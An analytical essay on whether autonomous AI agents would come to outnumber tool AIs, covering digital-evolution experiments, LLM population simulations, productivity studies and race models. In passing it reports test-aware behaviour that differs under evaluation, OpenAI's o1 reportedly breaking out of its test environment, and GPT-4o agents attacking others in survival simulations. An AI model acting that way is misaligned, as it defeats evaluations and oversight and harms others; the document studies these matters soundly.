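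*Computational Life* credits the first copiers mainly to programs modifying each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original team, now doubt this in *BFF*. They tested directly for copiers by running a program against random partners five times in a row and checking how much of it survived. In the soup, the first copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random and only 450,000 when they were drawn so that half the bytes were commands. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, but they needed it to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked certain kinds of copying between programs, copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The argument about agents starts with some agents already in use, so it depends only on the finding about spread, which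 still stands.

A bigger difficulty is that random programs cannot reproduce, so any copier that survived its first few encounters faced a population with almost no fitness. Tools are in a much better position, because customers keep and copy them too. A closer comparison is another experiment in *Computational Life*, which simulated the Z80, a real processor. The first copiers formed an ecosystem of several coexisting variants, but more robust copiers that used the processor's block-copying instructions later replaced them. In a Forth soup on a grid, by contrast, several kinds of copier were still competing long after the first takeover.

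### What selection for copying favours

A biology experiment from the 1960s shows what can happen when copying is all that counts. Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks it needs. He repeatedly moved some of the RNA to a fresh tube. After 74 generations, the strand had shrunk from about 4,500 bases to 218. Shorter strands copied faster, and because the tube supplied the enzyme, the RNA could lose most of what it had once encoded and still be copied.

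Ray reported similar shrinkage in Tierra in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. The smallest program that could copy itself had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps per copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In some other runs, programs shrank no further than 27 or 30 instructions. In Coreworld, an older system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, self-copying programs of two instructions often took over, while a more complex one that the researchers planted died out because it made errors when copying itself.

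None of these winners is an agent in any useful sense. A loop of 22 instructions carries out the same steps every time. An ability to plan would add instructions to copy and time to run them, and it would have to produce enough extra offspring to make up for both. If AI systems ever spread by copying alone, the winners might well be simpler than the agents people worry about.

Longer, more elaborate programs can win, however, if the environment rewards what they do. Which length does best depends on Tierra's rule for sharing out processor time, which Ray could change. Equal time for each program favours short ones. When longer programs got more than their proportional share, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. When the rule favoured neither short nor long programs, they stayed about 80 instructions long while the system executed between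 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. One very long run also produced a program that copied three instructions in each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique human programmers use to save time.

Digital replicators may not last. Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs had grown to about ten times their original length. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged, and programs that long could probably no longer copy themselves accurately.

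In Avida, a later system of the same family, programs earn extra running time by doing additional computations, which can make up for the disadvantage of being longer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes that researchers had passed on by word of mouth, including one about Avida organisms that behaved differently when tested. Programs can evolve to do this without understanding that they are being tested. If a test decides which programs may go on reproducing, and its conditions differ detectably from normal ones, mutants that avoid the unwanted behaviour only under test conditions will pass and keep that behaviour elsewhere. A company that chose its AI systems by a fixed test could get the same result, even if it had full control over copying.

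### Language models that compete and reproduce

Of the recent experiments that put language models into such populations, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to economic competition. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each problem involved two products of five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before its task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and its replacement got a reworded version of a prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan to win.

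In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. Average output there fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Prompts that led the model to work through the problem made it more accurate but also more expensive, and this market rewarded only low cost. At 160 tokens the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, so there was still pressure to write less.

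Each founding agent began with 5% of the population. In the market that charged for tokens, one founder's descendants made up the entire population by the end of 8 out of 10 runs. Because some lines will grow by luck alone, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version that replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. The largest line averaged 32% of the final population in the neutral version and 93% in the market that charged for tokens. Turnover was almost the same in both, at about two agents a round, so selection must account for much of the difference. In the market that fined agents for errors, the largest line averaged only 47%, but turnover was under one agent a round, so lines there may have had less time to spread.

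In this experiment, a small minority did take over, and the trait that spread was a tendency to answer without working the problem out. Agents usually use many more tokens than tools do, because they plan, act and check over many steps. A market that charges for tokens and does not reward better results would therefore probably select against agents.

Takeover can also be incomplete. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, each simulated user had a 0.25% chance per generation of randomly changing its choice of model or general attitude. In simulations of 2,000 generations, the population fluctuated around an equilibrium and never settled on a single type.

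Other simulations let the agents decide whether to reproduce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30 × 30 grid where they had to find energy to stay alive. The prompt described the surroundings and the possible actions, including creating offspring for 150 units of energy, but gave no instruction to survive or reproduce. With plenty of energy available, a population running on GPT-4o-mini grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic reproductive drive, but a simpler explanation is that the model used an option listed in the prompt.

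They also placed two agents side by side with almost no energy and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each condition may have had as few as six trials. These results compare how different models behave, but do not show whether a few aggressive agents would spread among many peaceful ones.

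The rules of reproduction can change such behaviour completely. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks disappeared when all agents survived but had to compete for mates. The paper attributes everything the agents did, including cooperation and hoarding, to what the model had learned in training. The attacks stopped because the same model was responding to a different situation, not because the agents had evolved peaceful habits over many generations. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents a larger world in which language-model agents must survive, reproduce and alter their surroundings. In any such world, a change in behaviour is evidence of selection only if researchers can separate it from the model's reaction to its prompt.

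In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) made the language model itself the replicator. Its "genome" is a 1,791-byte program that trains a new model of about 1.2 million parameters to recite the program's text. The new model's recitation is the genome of the next generation, and any mistakes in it are mutations. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the program. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the model copies but the computer never runs. A harmless mutation appeared in the comments, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

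In further experiments, selection improved these replicators, but the parts of the genome it did not act on drifted. An ability to pursue goals could be lost in the same way if it did not help replicators reproduce. Hintze also points out that a model copying its own file makes a perfect copy, so it replicates without evolving. Agents that copied themselves perfectly could still take over if they did so more often than tools did, but no new kinds of agent would appear.

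### Costs, surroundings and owners

In most of these worlds, a replicator doesn't have to obtain resources for its copies. In Tierra, for example, a new program automatically receives memory and a simulated processor. Copying a large language model's file is also easy, but somebody has to pay for the hardware to run the copy. Whether present systems can copy their own files and keep the copies running is a separate question. Reproduction by training takes much more computing than copying a file. Hintze tried to have Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, teach its offspring from its own output. This took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the offspring learned only part of what the parent knew. Such requirements reduce the number of copies per round, and they would most limit the systems that need the most computing power.

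The simulated worlds are also closed. Ray kept Tierra inside a virtual computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become hard-to-remove viruses. He also doubted that real machine code could evolve much, since almost any mutation breaks it. A closed world has fixed rules, and nobody outside reacts when one type becomes common, whereas in an economy competitors copy a successful product, suppliers raise prices and governments pass laws. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) distinguishes open systems, in which language agents also deal with people, financial systems and online communities, and notes that such an environment becomes partly autonomous. *OpenLife* (2026), an early attempt at an open system, ran only six agents, too few to tell selection from luck. They had network access and a limited budget for about twelve weeks, and the paper reports a first income earned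 from outside.

The most important difference is that nobody owns the programs in a soup, so no one compares their work or switches off the ones that only copy themselves. Even in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the customer pays for any answer, right or wrong. A real customer who got nine wrong answers out of ten would stop buying, unless they could not tell that the answers were wrong, as in the economy of Ely and Szentes, where buyers could not see exactly what a machine did. An owner can therefore stop a type that would have taken over a soup. An owner can also order a thousand copies of an agent that cannot copy itself, because it does useful work.

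None of these experiments started with a few agents among many tools and let people pay for either. A closer test would start with 10 agents and 990 tools, charge each one for the computing it uses, and let customers who see the results decide every month which ones to keep.

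## Whether agents outperform tools and people who use tools

Customers who compared results every month would keep adding agents only if agents did better work for the money. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would, because they act without waiting for a person and because the same freedom to act makes them more intelligent.

Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate working out the best action from carrying it out, so he expected tools to be extremely useful and far safer than agents.

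### Acting without waiting for a person

The first of Branwen's reasons rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the fraction of the time that a person's part takes, and suppose the AI's part becomes k times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Branwen gives the example of a trading algorithm whose human overseer takes up half the time of each decision. As long as she stays, speeding up the algorithm can at most double the speed of the process. The incentive to remove her grows as the algorithm gets faster. At the start, removing her would double the speed. Once the algorithm does its part in a tenth of the time, removing her would make the process eleven times as fast.

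People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by picking among moves that several programs suggested. Branwen writes that human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from about 2007, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. People who rely on a system also lose the skill they would need to correct it, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

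Most users also want a result more than advice. For example, they would rather be at their destination than know the best way there. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how following good advice could lead a user to convert her tool into an agent, in the sense of conversion used earlier. Suppose she asks the tool for the best plan that uses her resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be more capable than anything else she owns, so the best plan may be to let it do the work.

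### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen's second reason is that agency helps even with jobs that only require an answer, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to spend its effort on. It can examine some parts of an input more closely than others and compute for longer on difficult cases. During training, it can select the examples that would teach it most. In one simple textbook problem, choosing examples instead of drawing them at random reduces the number needed to reach an error rate ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% then takes about a hundred times as many random examples, but only about twice as many chosen ones.

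Learning by acting helps most when success is rare. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained only on it would have nothing to imitate. A system that controls the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

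Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only give an answer, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and that learning this was worth the training it took. It also doesn't account for whether the buyer can tell if the agent will refrain from acting. If she can't, the agent is worth less to her than a tool that has no way to act.

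However, a product can benefit from much of this agency without being an agent itself. AlphaGo learned by playing, but the finished program could recommend moves to a person. The "attention" that lets a model concentrate on parts of its input is standard in translation software, and it makes choices only within the computation. So the second reason mostly explains why developers use agent-like methods to build AI systems. It gives customers a reason to want agents only where the system has to learn on the job. In debugging an unfamiliar program, for example, each result determines what to try next, and a tool would have to hand every result back to its user.

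### Alternatives to full agency

The engineer Eric Drexler came to the opposite economic conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded job, which people and other services can combine. Branwen's essay lists the report as further reading and summarizes it as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler still expects there to be agents, and in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he takes it for granted that concerns about them are important.

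Tools and agents might also specialise. Training a very large model to predict existing data is an efficient way to turn computing power into ability, so such a model could do most of the reasoning while a thinner layer of software around it takes actions. An agent that consults fifty tool systems in a day raises demand for tools as well as agents. Agents could then remain a small share of AI systems by number, even if most work passed through an agent at some point.

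People could also limit how far ahead a system plans, for example by setting its task each morning and letting it plan no further than that evening. This would keep most of the speed, although a very capable system could still do a lot of damage in a day. Such a system is still an agent, so its success would support the claim that agents spread, but it would have less reason to gather power because its goals would be so short-term.

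In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain data, and it would answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty. They suggest using it for research and as a guard that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The second use would make the system more valuable as agents became more common.

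None of these proposals shows that buyers would choose the alternative. Whether they would depends on how much better an agent does than the next best arrangement, which usually includes a person.

### The rival is a person with the same tools

Grace points out that "human-level" performance keeps rising, because people keep getting better tools. An agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. If people can always get a tool version of whatever an agent can do, agents may never have an overwhelming lead at important tasks. Grace argues that a smaller gap means weaker pressure, so any loss of human control would be slower and easier to offset, for example by subsidising human involvement. She does not claim that people would stay ahead. In the model of a constant advantage, a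 smaller gap corresponds to a smaller s.

She finds three advantages that an agent might keep over a person with equally advanced tools. The first is that no equivalent tool may exist, for instance if training a capable enough system always produces an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that as developers train AI systems to be more effective, the systems tend to behave more like agents, whether or not anyone wants this. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But developers also build agents on purpose, because users ask for them, so such examples don't show that a capable tool is impossible.

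The second advantage is that an agent has access to the final goal at every step, whereas a tool that handles one part of a job does not. The third is a smoother interface. Someone who can multiply quickly in her head will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator. Grace thinks the first two may or may not matter, and the third matters most for brief, fast, unimportant tasks. Mental arithmetic helps people buy cheaper groceries, but it does not much improve their large financial decisions, for which anyone would use a calculator. She imagines agents ahead in quick exchanges with people and in strategic situations that change rapidly, while tools do most of the work on large single tasks such as advanced science.

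If passing work to a tool and back takes two minutes, it triples the time for a one-minute job and adds 0.3% to a ten-hour one. But a ten-hour job may involve many such exchanges, and 150 of them would add five hours. Grace's conclusion holds for large tasks that need a few big pieces of help, but is weaker for those that consist of hundreds of small steps, like much programming. Because there are so many brief tasks, agents could make up most of the systems in use while people still made the large decisions.

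Agents are also at a disadvantage as employees because their owners have trouble trusting them. Grace argues that a slightly misaligned system does what its owner wants a little less well, and that even a perfectly aligned one is worth less if its owner can't verify that it is aligned. When trust matters and agents are only a little better than people with tools, she expects that the job will often go to the people.

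Some tasks leave little room to improve on what people already do. Nobody can beat a good player at tic-tac-toe. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they could be. Weather is too chaotic for even a brilliant forecaster to predict much further ahead. Tasks leave more room when they are limited by thinking time or when success means beating an opponent. In a contest, the gains may cancel out, as when superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers. Each side would still want the better lawyer, so agents can spread through contests even when nobody ends up better off.

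### What the measurements compare

Many measurements compare an agent with a person who doesn't use AI. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. The time comparison leaves out tasks that the agents failed, but someone who hands a task to an agent doesn't know in advance whether it will succeed, and checking afterwards takes time.

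The time horizons that the research organisation METR reports have a similar limitation. A system's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Its 80% horizon is shorter. If the chance of failing were the same in every minute of work, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. Real failures need not follow that rule, but a buyer who needs reliability has to look at a much shorter horizon than the 50% one. The measure also becomes unreliable once a system can do nearly all the tasks in the test. And because the person's time only measures difficulty, a horizon of any length does not show whether a person using the same model would have done better.

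Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, made the more useful comparison. They built the digital workspaces of five office workers, such as a logistics manager and a backend developer, with 20,476 files in total. The 388 tasks require an agent to find the relevant files, identify the current versions and combine them. People working with AI met 80.7% of the grading criteria, compared with about 60% for the best autonomous agent and 43.3% for the average agent. Agents' scores fell from 57.6% on easy tasks to 40.5% on hard ones. These results support Grace on the quality of long, complicated work, although stronger models may have narrowed the gap since May 2026. They don't settle which arrangement is better value, because a person's hours cost far more than an agent's.

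AI tools may also help people less with agentic tasks than with other tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested consultants, data analysts and managers with and without AI. AI raised the quality of their work by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale for non-agentic tasks, but by only 0.27 points for agentic ones. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If it is real, people with tools offer agents the weakest competition on the tasks that someone would consider giving to an agent.

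### Writing more code and releasing a little more software

People have used agents most in software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for managing code, across three generations of AI. The three generations were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which take an assignment and return finished changes. They compared each adopter's output with that of a similarly active developer one year earlier.

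Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 36%. Supervised agents raised it by 109%, and autonomous agents added another 34% of the developer's original output. Differences in model quality explain some of the variation between these generations. Among early users of Claude Code, a supervised agent, the effect rose sharply once the stronger model Opus 4.5 came out. Developers may also adopt new products when they are about to be busy, which would inflate these estimates. The same method found gains of 14% for a paid GitHub subscription and 23% for Docker, neither of which is an AI product.

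Autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%. About 10 percentage points of the increase in releases came from autocomplete and 20 from supervised agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that there is no estimate for autonomous agents because they cannot release software directly. App marketplaces showed a pattern similar to that of commits and releases: the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

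Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with further work, such as review. The two are poor substitutes. (Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.) Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. If AI made code unlimited and the human work at the next stage stayed the same, that stage's output would grow by a factor of at most

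(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

With θ = 0.5, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

This limit applies as long as people do the later work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what one company did when it reached the limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) they produced. Ten months later, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many. After removing company-wide changes, the researchers attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI use. They call the results an upper bound because conditions were so favourable, with no limit on AI spending. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

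The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company made up the difference mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The rate at which developers undid changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this rate would not reflect slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

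The review bottleneck therefore supports both sides. As Grace would expect, it has so far reduced a huge advantage in writing code to a small advantage in finished software. But it is also the delay Branwen described, and this company responded as he predicted, by taking people out of part of the process.

The gains depend heavily on the kind of work. At the same company, AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The researchers see this as consistent with an earlier trial by METR, in which experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, those developers believed AI had made them faster. A buyer who relies on impressions could therefore keep an agent that slows her down.

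### One task worked through

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In one arrangement the paper analysed, a person asks a model for the finished work, reviews it, tries again if necessary, and does the job by hand if no result is satisfactory. Graders took over an hour to compare two pieces of work. They rated 47.6% of the results from the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as an expert's. Later models are better, but these figures are enough to show how the time spent reviewing and redoing work affects the time saved.

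Suppose that a person needs T hours for a task, that one attempt by an agent costs the equivalent of a hours of her time, and that checking it takes c hours. The attempt is acceptable with probability p, and if it isn't, she does the task herself. The agent then saves time on average if

pT > a + c

With a = 0.1, c = 1 and p = 0.476, the agent saves about 2.2 hours for a person who needs seven hours without AI. If her own tools let her finish in two hours, using the agent loses a little time. The agent saves time only when she would otherwise need more than about 2.3 hours. The agent is equally good in both cases, and the results differ only because her tools make her faster.

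Mistakes that get through also have a cost. For illustration, let the person with tools need five hours and make a serious mistake 1% of the time. Let the agent's work be acceptable 60% of the time, and let a reviewer miss one bad result in ten. If each mistake that gets through costs L hours to put right, the average total cost in hours is:

| Arrangement | Formula | L = 5 | L = 30 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
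| Agent, unchecked | 0.1 + 0.4L | 2.1 | 12.1 | 40.1 |
| Agent, checked | 2.9 + 0.0436L | 3.1 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Person with tools | 5 + 0.01L | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

The unchecked agent takes the least total time when a mistake adds less than about 8 hours. Between 8 and about 62 hours, using the agent and checking its work is fastest. Above that, the person with tools is fastest.

The upper boundary depends heavily on the quality of review. If overloaded reviewers missed a quarter of the bad results instead of a tenth, it would fall from 62 hours to about 26. It depends even more on the quality of the agent. If the agent's work were acceptable 90% of the time and reviewers still missed only a tenth of the bad results, the boundary would rise to about 3,800 hours, nearly two years of full-time work, because hardly more mistakes would get through than the person would make herself. Checking would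 then account for most of the remaining hours, so the temptation to skip it would grow. Skipping it would use the fewest hours overall when a mistake loses up to about 16 hours, twice the earlier figure.

Brief tasks are different, because checking one can take almost as long as doing it. If a person with tools needs three minutes and a check takes two, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time needs an average of 3.2 minutes of the person's time, even if its own attempt takes no time. It saves time only if nobody checks it. Grace's brief, fast tasks therefore favour agents only when the tasks are also unimportant, or when the agent is so reliable that checking adds little. A company with many kinds of work could sensibly use unchecked agents for some of it, checked agents for more, and people with tools for the rest. The agents' share would then depend on the mix of tasks and would rise as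 agents became more reliable.

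## How a few adopters press the rest to follow

A company that would rather keep people on a task may lose that option once a competitor hands the task to agents. Suppose ten firms sell the same product for $100 a unit, and each spends $95 to make it. One firm lets agents run its purchasing and customer service, which cuts its cost to $85. It lowers its price to $92, which still earns it $7 a unit instead of $5, and takes customers from the other nine. The others lose $3 on every unit if they match that price without changing their methods, and they lose their customers if they stay at $100.

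So the others adopt agents too. Their costs fall to $85, and competition pushes the price down to $90, which returns the margin to $5. No firm earns more per unit than it did at the start, because the savings went to customers. No firm can give up agents alone, since it would lose $5 a unit at the new price. This is conversion, and the ten firms still have the same owners.

The pressure is much weaker if the first adopter can't expand, because its rivals then lose only a few customers. It is also weaker if customers will pay extra to deal with people, or if the saving is so small that rivals can take years to respond. Between states, speed matters more than price. A country whose agents repair its computer networks in minutes puts pressure on any rival whose staff need hours, and the rival may not get a second chance if it loses a conflict.

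### The parable of the tribes

The American author Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, made a general argument of this kind about war. He imagines several tribes living within reach of each other. All can live in peace if all choose peace, but suppose one of them wants to expand and is strong enough to do it. He sees four possible outcomes for its neighbours:

- **Destruction.** The aggressor kills the people and takes their land.
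- **Absorption and transformation.** The aggressor conquers them and changes their society to serve its own purposes.
- **Withdrawal.** They flee to some remote place, and the aggressor's empire takes over their former home.
- **Imitation.** They defend themselves successfully, but to do so they have to adopt the aggressor's methods of organisation or its technology.

In all four cases the "ways of power" spread over more of the territory. Schmookler defines power as the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another. He thinks a single ambitious group can force all the others to care about power, even if people aren't warlike by nature, as long as societies can differ widely in how they live and no authority stands above them.

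Schmookler thinks withdrawal works only for a time, because powerful societies keep expanding, as Britain eventually did into Australia. Conquest changes a society most when the gap in power is widest. Rome transformed France and Spain more deeply than the Middle East, which already had organisation and technology comparable to Rome's. Imitation is most likely when people can see a threat growing nearby. His examples include the early cities of Mesopotamia, whose strength forced neighbouring populations to gather into cities of their own.

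For firms, the equivalents would be bankruptcy, takeover, retreat to customers who want human service, and adopting agents. A firm that imitates the adopters, unlike one that goes bankrupt or is taken over, gives them no business or assets, so the parable supports a rising share of numbers better than a rising share of resources.

### Neighbours that stayed different

Schmookler admits that weaker ways of life can survive beside stronger ones for centuries. Nomadic herders and settled farmers mostly coexisted, though not always peacefully, because herding and farming suited different land. Conquered peoples also keep their cultures. The Mongols conquered China more than once, yet Chinese culture absorbed them. Schmookler says their victories fit his theory because the Mongols were as advanced as anyone in warfare. Their absorption fits it less well, and he counts it among the limits on what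 conquest can change.

Costa Rica is a harder case for him because it abolished its army in 1948 and still has none. Armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua later that year and again in 1955, and each time Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States and survived. Its survival fits his claim that only power can stop power, but the power belonged largely to an alliance, and Costa Rica did not have to become a military society. Canada and the United States have not fought since 1815, although the United States now has about eight times as many people.

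Schmookler could answer that neither case is over. He claims that weakness loses "eventually" but sets no date, so no length of peace could refute his theory. That also makes the theory much less useful as a forecast. If coexistence can last for two centuries, anyone who argues that agents must prevail also has to address how quickly they would do so.

The parable also assumes that no authority governs the competitors, but firms within one country are subject to its laws. If a law requires a person to approve every loan and is well enforced, a bank gains nothing by removing that person, and its competitors have no reason to follow. States have no comparable authority above them, so the parable applies more directly to armies and intelligence services than to banks.

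### When caution survives a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how cautious teams would be when competing for one enormous prize. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

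A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth e times the safety level. However, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance at

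safety level = μ/(en)

Every team takes full precautions if μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is at least en, where e is the teams' enmity (how much they mind losing to each other) and n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams end in disaster half of the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but only reduces it to 60% for five.

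The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take more risks. If both teams know both capabilities, it is about 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

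We can apply this model to agents by treating human review as the precaution that firms drop to gain speed. A firm with much better products or data can keep its reviewers without losing its lead. The model fits best where being first is worth almost everything. Most markets, however, have many winners and repeat sales, and a supplier whose agents make expensive mistakes loses customers long before any race is over.

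A second group of models tracks which strategy spreads through a population of developers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers spend resources on precautions in every round of the race. Unsafe developers skip them and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out all their gains. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a safe developer that races only against an unsafe one collects small benefits along the way but never wins the prize.

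For example, let unsafe developers be 1.5 times as fast, let p be their chance of a setback, and ignore everything except the prize. Count payoffs per round, in units where a safe developer that won alone would get 1. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer gets 1.5(1 − p) against a safe one, which gets nothing, and two unsafe developers get 0.75(1 − p) each. Three results follow:

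- Everybody is better off with universal safety if p is above 33%.
- A lone unsafe developer among safe ones does better than they do if p is below 67%.
- In a population split evenly between the two types, the safe type does better only if p is above 78%.

In the first range above 33%, a few reckless developers can displace the careful ones even though every developer ends up worse off. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) divides the outcomes into three regions. In one, safety is best for everybody and spreads by itself, and in another the same is true of taking risks. Regulation is necessary only in the region between them, where safety is best but does not spread by itself.

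These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a safe developer gets nothing even when its unsafe rival fails. If the safe developer won the prize in those cases, each type would do better when rare for any p between about 43% and 67%, so the two would coexist. A market in which careful firms pick up the customers of careless ones after an accident would be closer to this version.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind in an experiment. Its main conclusion is that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, which suggests that the pressure acts mostly on those who are losing. Unsafe choices were less common at the highest level of personal risk, but the estimated effects of risk level were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the experiment is weak evidence that personal risk holds developers back.

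### Committed minorities

Firms also adopt AI agents because the firms they deal with use them. If a large buyer accepts offers only through its AI purchasing agents, suppliers may need agents of their own, even if these save them nothing.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) measured how large a stubborn minority has to be before everybody else adopts its convention. Each group usually contained 24 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a "name", which was a letter of the alphabet. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents normally remembered their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a group. With ten names available, groups running on three of the four models tested agreed on a single name by about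 round 15. Groups running on the fourth model, the oldest, took longer.

The tests of minorities used only two names. Ordinary agents began with memories of everyone using one name, while a few committed agents always used the other. The whole group switched to the second name when there were enough committed agents, and stayed mixed when there were fewer.

The share needed varied widely. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a committed group of 2% was enough in one case, which meant a single agent in a population of 48. On Llama-2-70b-Chat it took as much as 67%, which is no longer a minority. Groups on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned one of the two names without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical thresholds of 10% to 40% and an experiment with people that supported 25%.

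Much of the variation came from the names themselves. Individual agents showed no significant preference between the two at first, but after a few interactions groups tended toward one of them, a bias that testing agents individually would have missed. It took a much larger minority to overturn agreement on the favoured name than on the other.

An agent that only maximised its expected points would switch when more than half of its partners used the other name. A minority can succeed partly because agents react strongly to recent failures. Agents running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct switched names in their second interaction 97.3% of the time if the first had failed. A company, by contrast, would probably not reorganise its purchasing after one failed sale.

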